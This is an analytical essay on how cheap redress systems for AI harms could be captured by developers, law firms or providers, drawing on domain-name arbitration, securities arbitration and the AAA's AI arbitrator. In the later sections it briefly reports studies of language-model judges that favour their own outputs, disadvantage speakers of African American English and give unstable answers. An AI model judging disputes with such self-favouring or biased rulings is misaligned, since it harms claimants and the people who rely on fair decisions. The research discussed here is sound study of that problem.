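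In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems liable without fault and require them to carry insurance. Victims could have received up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other significant losses. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022. Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available, and insurers can charge careless operators more, but a victim whose claim the insurer refuses still needs a court or tribunal.

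In 2015, a group led by the British legal scholar Richard Susskind proposed a state-run online court for claims under £25,000. Software would help people understand their problem, a facilitator would try to settle it, and a judge would decide any unsettled cases, mostly on documents. The proposal was not about AI, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body that works on similar lines, has already handled an AI case. It can also order people and platforms to remove intimate images, including altered ones.

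In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline refused to pay and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered it to pay C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so he did not need the airline's records to prove his case.

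## Would a cheap redress system for AI harms be captured, and by whom?

A cheap redress system for AI harms would probably come to favour whoever chooses the provider, if that party has many claims and can see how each provider rules. Under terms like OpenAI's, that party is the developer. If users chose, the system would mainly favour law firms and claims companies that file for thousands of users, because a single user has too little at stake to study providers' records. Even if developers did not choose the provider, they could influence the system by writing its rules, funding it or supplying its experts. A mildly biased system would still leave many people better off than they are now, as long as they could also go to court.

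### A model of forum choice

Suppose a complainant has a claim worth *V*. Provider *j* charges the complainant a fee *c*ⱼ, and complainants win there with probability *p*ⱼ. On average, filing with that provider is worth

*p*ⱼ × *V* − *c*ⱼ

and the complainant should choose the provider for which this figure is highest. On a $5,000 claim, two extra points in the odds are worth 0.02 × $5,000 = $100, so the complainant should accept a fee up to $100 higher to get them. A respondent who can choose the provider wants the lowest total of expected award and fees.

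A provider that earns a fee per case has an incentive to attract more cases from the party that chooses the provider. It can cut its fee, which reduces its income per case, or improve that party's odds of winning, which harms only the other side. Improving the odds attracts cases only if the choosing party can find out how the provider's panelists rule and the provider can influence the rulings, for example by deciding which panelist gets which case.

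Judges on a fixed salary can have the same incentive. Reilly and Klerman (2016), in *Forum Selling*, argued that some judges want more cases for prestige, local benefits or re-election, and so make the law friendlier to plaintiffs, who choose the court. Klerman's *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) gives the example of a federal court in eastern Texas. Its judges openly sought patent cases and received more than a quarter of the national total, although no major technology company was based there.

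Suppose a developer faces 10,000 claims a year of $5,000 each. A change of one percentage point in the odds of winning is worth 10,000 × $5,000 × 0.01 = $500,000 a year to the developer, but $5,000 × 0.01 = $50 to a single claimant.

The claimant and the developer have the same amount at stake in each claim, but the developer can spread the cost of research over all the claims against it. If a study of the providers' past rulings cost $2,000, a claimant would recover the money only if win rates differed between providers by at least 40 percentage points, while the developer would need a difference of only 0.004 points. The developer's business also matters far more to the provider. At $500 a case, claims against the developer would bring in $5 million a year, whereas a dissatisfied claimant will probably never have another case to take elsewhere.

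### How the result depends on who chooses

If the complainant chooses the provider, providers gain by ruling for complainants, as critics of the UDRP feared. Klerman (2020), in *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes*, concluded that trademark owners had chosen providers for their rulings, not their speed. Kesan and Gallo concluded the opposite. Klerman's evidence against speed is that WIPO gained cases while becoming slower, but that doesn't show that trademark owners chose it for its rulings.

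If the respondent chooses the provider, it usually does so by contract before any dispute exists. Providers then gain by keeping awards low, but they also need people to file claims. A claimant who values the time and trouble of filing at $200 will still file a $5,000 claim unless the chance of winning is below 4 per cent, so a provider can favour the respondent a good deal before it runs out of cases.

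The respondent can also threaten to switch arbitration providers. OpenAI can change its terms on 30 days' notice, and its arbitration clause covers claims that predate the current terms. If it replaced its current provider, NAM, the new one could hear old claims too, except from users who opted out of the change within 30 days. NAM therefore has a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied, though this doesn't show how its arbitrators rule.

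If both sides choose the arbitrator, the result depends on what each side knows. When both know the records of the arbitrators on a list, each strikes the names that most favour the other, which leaves those in the middle. Most investors in securities arbitration do not know these records, and the 2025 version of Egan, Matvos and Seru's *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* estimates that industry-friendly arbitrators are 50 per cent more likely to be chosen.

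In their model, this pushes even arbitrators who would prefer to be fair toward the firms. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties pick them, and only the firms know how each arbitrator tends to rule, so each one gains by being slightly friendlier to the industry than the others on the list. If arbitrators cared only about money, they would all become as friendly to firms as possible. In practice, their own sense of a fair award stops them partway.

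Egan and his co-authors estimated that awards would be $60,000 higher on average, or 8 per cent of the amount claimed, if neither side had a say in choosing the arbitrators. About 60 per cent of the difference comes from firms' better use of their strikes, and the rest comes from the whole pool of arbitrators shifting towards the industry. A well-informed investor can avoid the first problem but not the second. The estimates depend on the assumption that investors know nothing about arbitrators' records. This is too strong for investors with specialist lawyers, because the researchers found that such lawyers reduce the firms' advantage.

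If neither side chooses the provider, it cannot attract more cases by favouring one of them. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal comes close to this, since neither Air Canada nor its customer picked the tribunal from a list of competitors. A party that wants better odds then has to influence the people who write the rules, set the budget or appoint the decision-makers.

### Three possible designs

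The table applies the model to three ways of handling AI harms.

| Design | Who chooses the provider | Closest precedent | Who could capture it | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels that order the removal of deepfakes | Complainant | UDRP | Firms that file removal requests in bulk | People who post lawful images |
| Arbitration of injury claims under a developer's terms | Developer | Consumer debt and employment arbitration | Developer | Injured users |
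| Bodies chosen by users and paid by developers | User | EU platform dispute bodies | Law firms, claims companies and user groups | Developers, and customers if prices rise |

The platform decides whether to remove an intimate deepfake. All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty for breaking the American duty to remove such images as $53,088 per violation. Suppose a disputed image earns the platform $1 and the Federal Trade Commission imposes the maximum penalty for one wrongful refusal in a thousand. Refusing a valid request then costs the platform about $53 on average, so it profits from keeping the image only if it is at least 98 per cent sure that the request is invalid. A platform following this incentive would remove many lawful images.

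A neutral panel could judge more carefully, because it would not be risking its own money. But if panels worked like the UDRP, complainants would choose the provider, and the person who posted the image would often not respond. Victims would care most about speed, since an image can spread within hours. Providers competing on speed would have little time to hear from the poster.

Most removal cases would still be easy, but extending the system to other kinds of deepfake would be dangerous. A politician's staff could then report satire or a genuine but embarrassing recording, and they would file often enough to learn which provider removed the most content.

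In injury claims under a developer's terms, the developer is the repeat player, as the banks were at NAF. But the banks brought the claims and wanted NAF to process as many as possible, while a developer is defending itself and wants as few as possible. This is closer to employment arbitration, in which Colvin found that employees won less often against employers who appeared repeatedly.

A developer may therefore gain more by delaying and obstructing arbitration than by improving its odds of winning. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), the Texas mother who told senators about Character.AI's terms also testified that the company had forced her family into arbitration and then refused to take part. If she is right, the clause kept the family out of court without giving them a decision anywhere else. She also claimed that the company had tried to limit its liability to $100, which the company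 denies in Slashdot's *After Child's Trauma, Chatbot Maker Allegedly Forced Mom To Arbitration* (2025). One of her lawyers pointed to terms that capped liability at $100 or the amount the boy had paid, whichever was greater.

Developers may also try to send the claims of people who never accepted the terms to arbitration. MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reports that Google and Character.AI's founders wanted parents' own claims to go to arbitration although the parents had not signed anything.

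If users choose the provider and developers pay for it, providers gain by ruling for users. An individual user wouldn't know which provider to pick, but a law firm that took 30 per cent of each award would. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point across 10,000 claims would add $500,000 in awards. The firm's share would be $150,000, more than enough to pay for research on providers. The firm could also move all 10,000 claims to another provider at once.

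Fees would give claimants' firms another advantage. Suppose the developer must pay the provider $500 for every case, and a weak $5,000 claim has a 5 per cent chance of success. The claim is worth $250 on average, but fighting it costs the developer $750 on average, plus its own legal costs. The developer should therefore settle for anything up to $750, and a claims company that knows this can profit from filing thousands of weak claims.

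The EU platform bodies have shown little sign of capture so far, but they are a poor test because their decisions do not bind platforms and rarely involve much money. If a similar body could order a developer to pay $5,000, both sides would have much more reason to influence its rulings.

### Where the comparison with domain names fails

Causation is much harder to prove in an AI injury case than bad faith is in a domain name case. AI injury cases are therefore more expensive, and their outcomes depend more on the decision-maker's own outlook.

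Egan and his co-authors measured that influence in securities cases, which also involve disputed facts and losses. The arbitrator's identity explained 36 per cent of the variation in awards beyond what the features of the case explained. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 on a median claim of $240,000. Bias would also be harder to detect in AI injury cases than in domain name cases, because nobody knows how often claimants ought to win.

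Unlike domain name holders, AI developers hold much of the evidence that the other side needs. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using Character.AI, told the same Senate hearing that the company had withheld his last messages from her as confidential trade secrets. Her lawyers had seen them only because she had sued. A panel without power to order disclosure would often rule for the developer because the claimant could not prove the case. A developer choosing between providers could therefore gain an advantage by picking the one with the weakest disclosure rules, even if that provider's panelists were unbiased.

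A domain name also has one holder and one registrar, while several companies may share responsibility for an AI product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) studies redress in AI supply chains, the sequences of firms that build, adapt and sell a system. It argues that a remedy must be technically and legally possible, and that every firm needed to carry it out must agree or be compelled to act. A hospital can stop using a faulty diagnostic tool, for example, but only the developer can correct the model.

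The same study separates stopping a harm, restoring the person's earlier position, paying compensation and preventing the next case. A domain transfer stops the harm and, in most cases, puts the trademark owner back in control. An injured chatbot user usually needs money, and no intermediary holds the developer's money the way a registrar controls a domain. A court can enforce a binding award against OpenAI or Google, but a victim may never find the anonymous maker of a deepfake app. If awards were not binding, developers could ignore a provider they thought biased, as Meta appears to ignore many EU decisions.

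AI claimants can also organise in ways that domain holders never have. Domain holders lose different names to different companies, so a lawyer has little reason to collect their cases. One faulty chatbot update could injure thousands of people in similar ways, and a single law firm could represent them all. OpenAI's practice of grouping claims into batches of up to 50 reduces the firm's leverage over fees but does not stop it from learning how NAM's arbitrators rule.

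Even so, the developer would usually know more, because it takes part in every claim against it, while each law firm sees only its own. Settlements with undisclosed terms widen the gap. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits without admitting liability, Fortune (2026) reported. They did not disclose the terms, so the next family to sue won't know what those claims settled for.

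### Influence over rules, money and appointments

A developer that writes the rules may not need an arbitration provider that favors it, because it can cap what claimants recover. Suppose claimants win half of the same 10,000 claims. A claimant who pays OpenAI $20 a month faces a cap of $240. If courts enforced that cap in full, the expected payout per claim would fall from $2,500 to $120, and the developer would save $23.8 million. To save as much by making claimants lose more often, it would need to lower their chance of winning by nearly 48 percentage points. Most people would not bother to file for $120, so claimants' win rate could look fair while the system paid almost nothing.

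Legislatures can override such caps, so developers have a strong interest in the law as well. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed experts about how the industry influences AI policy. The experts named agenda-setting (deciding what policymakers discuss) in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. These are informed opinions about how influence works, and they do not measure how much it changes the law.

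*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for documented cases of regulatory capture. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a common argument was that regulation stifles innovation. The study also found lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, disputed readings of privacy and copyright law, and former policymakers who went to work for AI companies.

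Officials may also depend on the industry for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn for advice to the leading technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. A new redress body would face this problem early, because it would need to define what makes a chatbot defective and decide which logs a developer must keep.

A redress body can depend on its funder even when nobody chooses the provider. Meta's Oversight Board has no competitor for Meta's cases, and a separate trust pays for it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trust began with $130 million for six years and that Meta tops it up periodically. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board will eventually need more. An AI redress body funded by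 voluntary payments from developers would depend on them in the same way each time a grant ran out.

Appointments carry a risk of capture because few people understand both AI systems and the injuries they may cause. Kalkar and her co-authors found that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies, and they cite a warning that shared social networks and ideas could produce a "monoculture". The UDRP raises a similar concern because most of its panelists are trademark lawyers. Someone who has spent ten years building chatbots may honestly see a harmful answer as an unavoidable error where another expert would see a defect.

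Auditing is the closest current example of AI developers choosing their own judges. They generally decide who tests their systems, and they often pay for the work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that companies may "opinion-shop" for lenient auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could similarly go to another credit rating agency if the first did not give their securities a top rating, so ratings stopped reflecting the real risk.

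Biased audits could affect redress directly. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that sets up a pilot with up to five private verifiers of AI systems. According to Kalkar and her co-authors, companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. If companies could choose their verifier, a lenient one would improve their odds in every later lawsuit, even before an impartial judge. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would also protect verifiers of the most advanced models from lawsuits unless their misconduct was wilful, so an injured person could rarely sue a careless one.

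Some scholars think public control would be no safer from capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central government regulator would face pressure from AI companies and from professions that AI threatens, including law, teaching and health care. Lawyers might oppose a cheap redress forum because they earn money from expensive disputes. *Both eyes open* (2023) suggests that many private regulators would be harder to capture than one public body, since a company would have to collude with most of them.

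That argument fails if the company can choose among the regulators, because it then needs only one lenient regulator. Eastern Texas became the centre of American patent litigation even though most other courts did nothing to attract the cases. Competition between providers protects the weaker party only if the stronger party can't choose where cases go.

### A biased forum or none at all

Even if all these incentives exist, they could do little damage. Most UDRP disputes were plain cybersquatting, which any reasonable panelist would decide the same way, so a provider's leanings affect only close cases. Disputes over removing intimate deepfakes would probably be a similar mix. Arbitrators' sense of fairness also limits bias, as it did in securities arbitration.

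Without a cheap redress system, most people get no redress. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (*What Comes After Harm?*, 2025) examined 1,060 reported AI incidents from a public database, using a language model to classify what followed each one. The organisation responsible made some kind of statement in 51 per cent of incidents. Only 15 per cent led to any remedy, 6 per cent to compensation, and 4 per cent to the withdrawal of a product or feature.

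These figures could be too low or too high. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it misses private settlements. But incidents that reach the news probably get more attention from companies than ordinary ones, so the typical victim may do worse than the figures suggest. The language model's classifications of actions matched those of human coders 87 per cent of the time. The 6 per cent is a share of incidents, not people, and some incidents may not have deserved compensation.

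If a cheap AI forum were as biased as Egan and his co-authors estimate securities arbitration to be, the bias would reduce a claim's expected value by 8 per cent of the amount claimed. A $5,000 claim with an even chance of success would be worth $2,100 instead of $2,500. Without the forum, most claimants would get nothing, because few lawyers would take a $5,000 injury claim to trial when their fees would exceed the award.

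The bias would weaken the developer's reason to improve its product, but less than having no forum would. Across 10,000 such claims, the developer would pay $21 million in the biased forum and $25 million in a fair one. A safety improvement that prevented all the injuries for $23 million would therefore be worth buying only under the fair forum, while one that did so for $10 million would be worth buying under either. With no forum, neither improvement would save the developer money.

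This defence of a biased forum holds only if people can go elsewhere. For a family with a $1 million claim, the same 8 per cent is $80,000, and a lawyer might well take the case to court for a share of the award. Small claims can also be worth more in court if many people bring them together, as authors did when they sued Anthropic. Domain name holders and trademark owners can still sue after a UDRP decision, but OpenAI's users, unless they opt out of arbitration, can sue only individually and only over small claims.

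## What changes when AI writes the claims or decides them?

AI lowers the cost of arguing a case and of deciding one. So far it has brought invented citations and unsupported arguments into UDRP cases, but no clear surge in the number of cases. AI systems that draft decisions are newer. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched one in November 2025, and it had not produced an award by March 2026. If such systems spread, whoever chooses and configures the model will hold the power that providers had when they assigned panelists to cases. One setting would affect every case, but bias would also be much easier to measure.

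### More filings, or worse ones?

If a chatbot cuts the effort of filing a $5,000 claim from $200 worth to $20 worth, the claim becomes worth filing at a 0.4 per cent chance of winning instead of 4 per cent. Bodies that charge claimants nothing should therefore expect many more weak claims. The UDRP has some protection because a complainant at WIPO pays at least $1,500 even if AI writes the complaint. Answering a complaint is usually free, so AI should change the answers more than the complaints.

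WIPO handled more than 6,200 domain name cases in 2025, its highest number ever, and did not attribute the record to AI. That count includes country-code domains. Across all providers, UDRP decisions fell that year.

There is more evidence about quality. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI. The list had passed 500 decisions by November 2025, though it covers only cases where somebody noticed the invented material.

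UDRP panels have faced the same problem. In a dispute over upscaleavenues.com, a Virginia real estate broker without a lawyer cited several decisions that do not exist and others that did not support his argument. According to Domain Name Wire's *Real estate broker files cybersquatting claim with bogus citations* (2025), the panelist called AI the most charitable explanation for the citations and still found reverse domain name hijacking. The broker had signed an agreement to share the trademark with the respondent, his former business partner, so the complaint would have failed even with accurate citations.

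In early 2026, the holder of grinderscape.org defended the name at the Czech Arbitration Court against a complaint from Jagex, a game company. The holder's response quoted a decision that does not exist and attributed to WIPO's guidance a passage that is not in it. The panelist apparently did not notice, and the holder won. Jagex then filed the case again at WIPO, arguing that the invented quotations had tainted the first decision.

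In WIPO's *Jagex Limited v. R.S.H Grinder, GSS* (2026), three panelists called invented references serious misconduct but refused to reopen the case. The Czech panelist had rejected the first complaint because the name did not resemble the trademark closely enough. Neither invented quotation concerned that point, and both stated principles that panels do follow. If the panel had accepted the second complaint, losing complainants could have used an opponent's AI errors to get a new decision from another provider.

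In the temu.ai case, the holder argued that the owner of the online marketplace Temu had no enforceable trademark in China in 2022. *Business Divorce Dressed Up as Cybersquatting Ends in RDNH Finding* (Raheja, 2026), a digest of recent cases, quotes the panelist's remark that this irrelevant argument "may be the result of the Response being generated by AI". The defence failed more because of the facts than because of any use of AI, although the digest's headline for the case says that AI helped to sink it. The holder had registered the name at about the time of Temu's launch and gave two contradictory reasons for doing so, an aerial-imaging project and a domain investment. There was no evidence that the project existed.

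Panels object to unsupported claims more than to AI. Meuwissen reviews a dozen WIPO cases in *From AI-Generated Complaints to Hallucinated Precedents and AI-Generated Evidence*. One panel accepted a ChatGPT search as useful evidence because the complainant had supplied the exact question and answer. Another gave no weight to two business plans, probably written by AI, because nothing else suggested that the businesses were real. Meuwissen also lists signs of AI drafting, such as a formal third-person style from someone without a lawyer, or "defendant" in place of "respondent". These signs are weak, and a panelist who relied on them could distrust an honest domain holder who writes formally.

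AI could also reduce defaults, in which the respondent never answers the complaint. Full System, the Italian company that lost openmail.com this way, could now produce a basic defence in minutes with AI. Meuwissen expects more respondents to do this, but the panelist would still need evidence that Full System's business existed.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The AAA's system handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, and both sides must agree to use it. The AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey (McKinsey, 2025), and it runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) reports that the system was trained on about 1,400 documents-only construction cases, which experts supplemented with labelled examples. Few other kinds of dispute have such a uniform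 set of past decisions, so the system will be harder to extend to them.

The table follows the process in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*.

| What the software does | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources | The parties, who can correct it |
| Writes a case summary, a timeline and a list of key issues | The parties, who can send comments to the arbitrator |
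| Analyses the key issues | The human arbitrator only |
| Drafts an award | The human arbitrator, who can change it and then signs it |

The parties can correct the software's account of their arguments but not its reasoning about who should win, because they never see the analysis or the draft award. The human arbitrator reads a finished draft before deciding, and people tend to accept an answer that a computer has prepared. The best sign of independent judgement would be how often arbitrators change the result in the draft, and the AAA would have to publish that figure.

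The AAA estimates that its AI arbitrator saves 20 to 25 per cent of the time and at least 35 per cent of the cost. It calls these early results, but the same figures were circulating in December 2025, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had still not issued an award in March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The estimates therefore cannot have come from completed cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives a larger time saving, from 60–75 days to 30–45. No figures exist yet on whether the awards are fair.

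The AAA expects to extend the system to consumer and employment disputes, where the company usually writes the arbitration clause. Requiring both sides to consent protects customers less if they consented by accepting terms years earlier. For the choice to mean much, the AAA would have to ask them again after the dispute arose.

Courts have only begun to consider how far an arbitrator may rely on AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without ruling on the accusation. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. California's Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative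 AI.

### How language models decide test cases

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which was strongly influenced by precedent. Prompting the model to behave more like a human judge made no difference.

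The same two researchers tested GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided earlier. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent of the time for the judges. That is a strong result for disputes with a clear legal answer, but it is less informative about chatbot injuries, where the legal question may be whether a product was reasonably safe and experts disagree.

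Models were much less consistent on close questions. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), wrote 500 questions based on real court cases and asked each model repeatedly which side should win. Even with the settings that make answers as repeatable as possible, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 gave conflicting answers to roughly a tenth to a half of the questions, depending on the model. Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), found that answers about the meaning of legal texts changed with the phrasing of the question and the choice of model.

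The way a person writes can also affect an AI's decision. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked models to convict or acquit imaginary defendants based on a short sample of their speech. The models convicted 69 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62 per cent of speakers of standard American English. Claimants who write their own complaints could face the same disadvantage, though having a chatbot rewrite the complaint might remove it.

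Apart from GPT-5, these models are at least two years old, and newer ones may be steadier. None of the experiments tested a model on a UDRP file or a claim against an AI developer.

### Who gains power over the result

Cheaper decisions would weaken the leverage that fees give claimants' law firms. If an automated decision cost $20 instead of $500, the developer in the earlier example would pay at most $270 to settle a weak claim, down from $750.

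Providers could become keener to attract cases, however. If software did the panelist's work for $20 and WIPO's fee stayed the same, WIPO would keep $1,480 of it instead of $500, so losing a case to another provider would cost it almost three times as much. Competition should push the fee down where the party that chooses the provider also pays, as in most UDRP cases. Where the other party pays, the one choosing has no reason to look for a lower price.

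The provider would also gain a more precise way to influence results. NAF had to find people who leaned towards creditors, and not all of its arbitrators did. A provider that configures a model can write an instruction instead. If a developer has not produced its logs, for example, the provider could instruct the model either to presume that the logs would have helped the claimant or to decide on the evidence submitted. In many cases that choice would determine who wins. Geist identified NAF's six busiest panelists by counting published decisions, but nobody could find an instruction that way.

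If the developer chooses the arbitration provider, providers could compete by giving their AI models instructions that suit developers. In securities cases, human arbitrators' sense of a fair award limited similar competition. A provider that used a model to decide cases would meet less resistance, unless the human who signs the award objected.

A single model also repeats its errors. NAF's arbitrators decided the cases of 230 California debtors in opposite ways. One consistent model would have treated these debtors alike, so their outcomes would not have depended on which arbitrator they got, but all of them could have lost.

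Repeat players could learn to exploit the model as well. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision on its own submission. The simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator, according to the association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026). Someone with a single claim could use such a tool to learn the likely result before filing, which would reduce the advantage of firms that know the arbitrators.

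A firm with thousands of claims could also test which wording wins most often. If each test cost $50, trying 100 versions of an argument would cost $5,000. A version that raised the chance of winning by one percentage point would earn 100 times that amount across the 10,000 claims in the earlier example.

### Running the same file twice

Human panelists cannot decide a case again as if they had never seen it, so a fair comparison needs many similar cases, as in the 16-month trial described earlier. With a model, a researcher can run the same case file twice, changing only one detail, such as the developer's name.

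Suppose that replacing a developer's name with an invented one moves 3 per cent of results towards the claimant and 1 per cent away, a net effect of two percentage points. Running about 800 files with both the real and the invented name would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect. Comparing two separate groups of cases would take about 8,200 cases in each group for the same chance, if claimants win around 70 per cent of cases. A researcher could use the same files to test the effect of a different instruction, a complaint in plainer English or a new version of the model. If the model's answers vary from run to run, each file needs several runs.

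The tester would need the parties' submissions, the full instructions and the exact version of the model, all of which the provider controls. The test also leaves out the human arbitrator, who may correct the model's bias or add to it. A difference between two runs does not show which result was right.

### When the developer's own model is the judge

The AAA's system does not face this conflict, because it hears only construction disputes and OpenAI's terms send users to a different provider, NAM. But if the AAA extends the system to consumer claims, a customer might bring a claim against a company whose chatbot runs on OpenAI's models, and software that also runs on OpenAI's models would draft the award.

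An AI judge could show favouritism without its developer intending it. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and of people. The preference grew stronger as the researchers trained a model to recognise its own writing. A model deciding a dispute over a chatbot's advice might similarly judge the advice reasonable because it would have given the same advice. It might also favour a party that had used it to write a submission.

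The developer would have practical advantages too. It could test its defence on the model as often as it liked, with better access than any claimant. It would also control updates to the model, so a new version could change results in pending cases. It might receive the claimant's confidential filings unless the provider's contract prevented this.

Using a rival's model would remove most of these advantages but create another conflict of interest. A rival might gain from a large award against a competitor, though it would also benefit from a narrow definition of a defective chatbot, because the same definition would apply to its own. Swapping the developers' names in the files would reveal favouritism towards one company but not leniency towards all of them. To detect that leniency, people with no stake in the industry would have to decide a sample of the same files for comparison.

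## Which design features resist capture, and what do they cost?

The features that resist capture best stop the parties from choosing the provider or the person who decides, so that neither the provider nor the decision-maker gains much by pleasing one side. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, rotates its decision-makers, and Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which has no competitor, handles more than 200,000 complaints a year. But a single body can fall months behind, and politicians can change its leaders and its rules. Strike lists, appeals and penalties are easier to add to an existing system, but they mostly help parties with the knowledge and money to use them.

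### Choosing the provider

Under random assignment, a provider would get the same number of cases however it ruled, so it would have no reason to please complainants. Mueller considered this in 2000 and rejected it because a slow or expensive provider would keep its cases too. ICANN would then have to regulate prices and performance as well as run the assignment, and he expected the parties to end up paying for the extra staff.

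Adjibi and colleagues suggest that ICANN could get round this objection by scoring providers on objective measures and sending more cases to the better ones. The choice of measures would matter, because scoring on speed alone would reward hasty decisions and scoring on win rates would bring back the original bias. ICANN has not tried random assignment in either form, so its drawbacks in practice are unknown.

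Mueller wanted registrars to choose the provider for the names they register. He thought their incentives were balanced, because they earn money from domain name holders and do not want to lose registrations without good reason, but also value trademark owners as customers. Holders who disliked their registrar's choice could move the name to a different one.

Few people who buy a name for a few dollars would compare dispute providers. The customers most likely to do so are cybersquatters, who would want the most lenient provider, and companies that register thousands of names to protect their trademarks. A registrar that specialised in either group could choose a provider that suited that group. The proposal also needs an extra rule for disputes that involve names at several registrars, which Adjibi and colleagues found in about 2 per cent of cases. The proposal would be harder to apply to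 AI harms, because the app stores and cloud companies that could take the registrar's role earn money from AI developers, and some develop AI themselves.

Nominet has a simpler arrangement, a single service for all .uk disputes. WIPO has administered the cases since 7 July 2026. According to Nominet's *About the DRS*, Nominet still controls the policy, and the panel of experts, the order in which they receive cases and the appeals have not changed. WIPO competes for UDRP cases but cannot attract .uk complaints by appointing sympathetic experts. GigaLaw's *WIPO Tackles .uk Disputes* reports more than 600 disputes in 2025, a small caseload, so the service is a weak test of how a single body copes with volume.

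### Choosing the decision-maker

Rotation stops a provider from rewarding panelists for their rulings. Under Nominet's *Dispute Resolution Service Policy*, each new case goes to the next expert on the list. WIPO did not use rotation. Mueller was on its list, but by late 2000 WIPO had never given him a case, and he had sat only when a respondent nominated him for a three-member panel. WIPO may have had innocent reasons, but under rotation he would have been assigned a case eventually. The main drawback of rotation is the work of keeping a separate list for each language and subject.

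In 2024, 276 of Nominet's 608 complaints (45 per cent) ended in a transfer, according to its *UK Domain Dispute Resolution 2024* (2025), compared with about 78 per cent of UDRP filings between 2013 and 2020. This gap doesn't show how much rotation helps, because Nominet's system differs in other ways. Filing a .uk complaint is free, so weaker cases enter the system, and some complainants drop out when they have to pay for a decision. Nominet also offers free mediation once the respondent answers.

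Strike lists let both sides help choose the arbitrator, but they leave firms with the advantage already seen in American securities arbitration. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which runs that system, sends both sides each arbitrator's past awards and known conflicts. Suppose ten arbitrators could be ranked from 1, the friendliest to investors, to 10, the friendliest to brokerage firms, and each side can strike four. If both sides know the ranking, only 5 and 6 remain, and their average is 5.5, the same as for the whole list. If only the firm knows it, the firm strikes 1 to 4, the investor strikes at random, and the expected average rises to 7.5.

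Egan and his co-authors found this advantage even though investors receive the records. Drawing arbitrators at random, and letting a party remove one only for a stated conflict of interest, would better protect a person with a single claim. But each side would occasionally get an arbitrator it had good reason to fear.

Three-member panels reduce the influence of any one appointment. Adjibi and colleagues support requiring them in every UDRP case and found that they take only about a week longer than single panelists. Money is a larger obstacle than time. At WIPO's prices a panel of three costs $2,500 more, so using one for all 8,476 decisions of 2025 would have cost up to $21 million extra. The requirement would also do little for most respondents, who never answer and so nominate nobody. Limiting it to contested cases, about 30 per cent of the total, would cut the extra cost to about $6.4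 million.

### The UK Financial Ombudsman Service

Parliament set up the Financial Ombudsman Service, and neither side can take a complaint to a rival ombudsman. Firms pay a compulsory levy, plus a fee for each case after their first three in a year, even when they win. Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026) gives the fee as £650. The service earns more when complaints rise, but it cannot win complaints from a competitor by favouring customers, and firms cannot punish it by leaving.

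A body without competitors can still be slow. In the year to March 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service received 305,918 complaints and resolved 227,445, so its queue grew by about 78,000 cases, roughly four months' work. The next year it received 214,600 and resolved slightly more, according to *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, so most of the extra queue probably remained.

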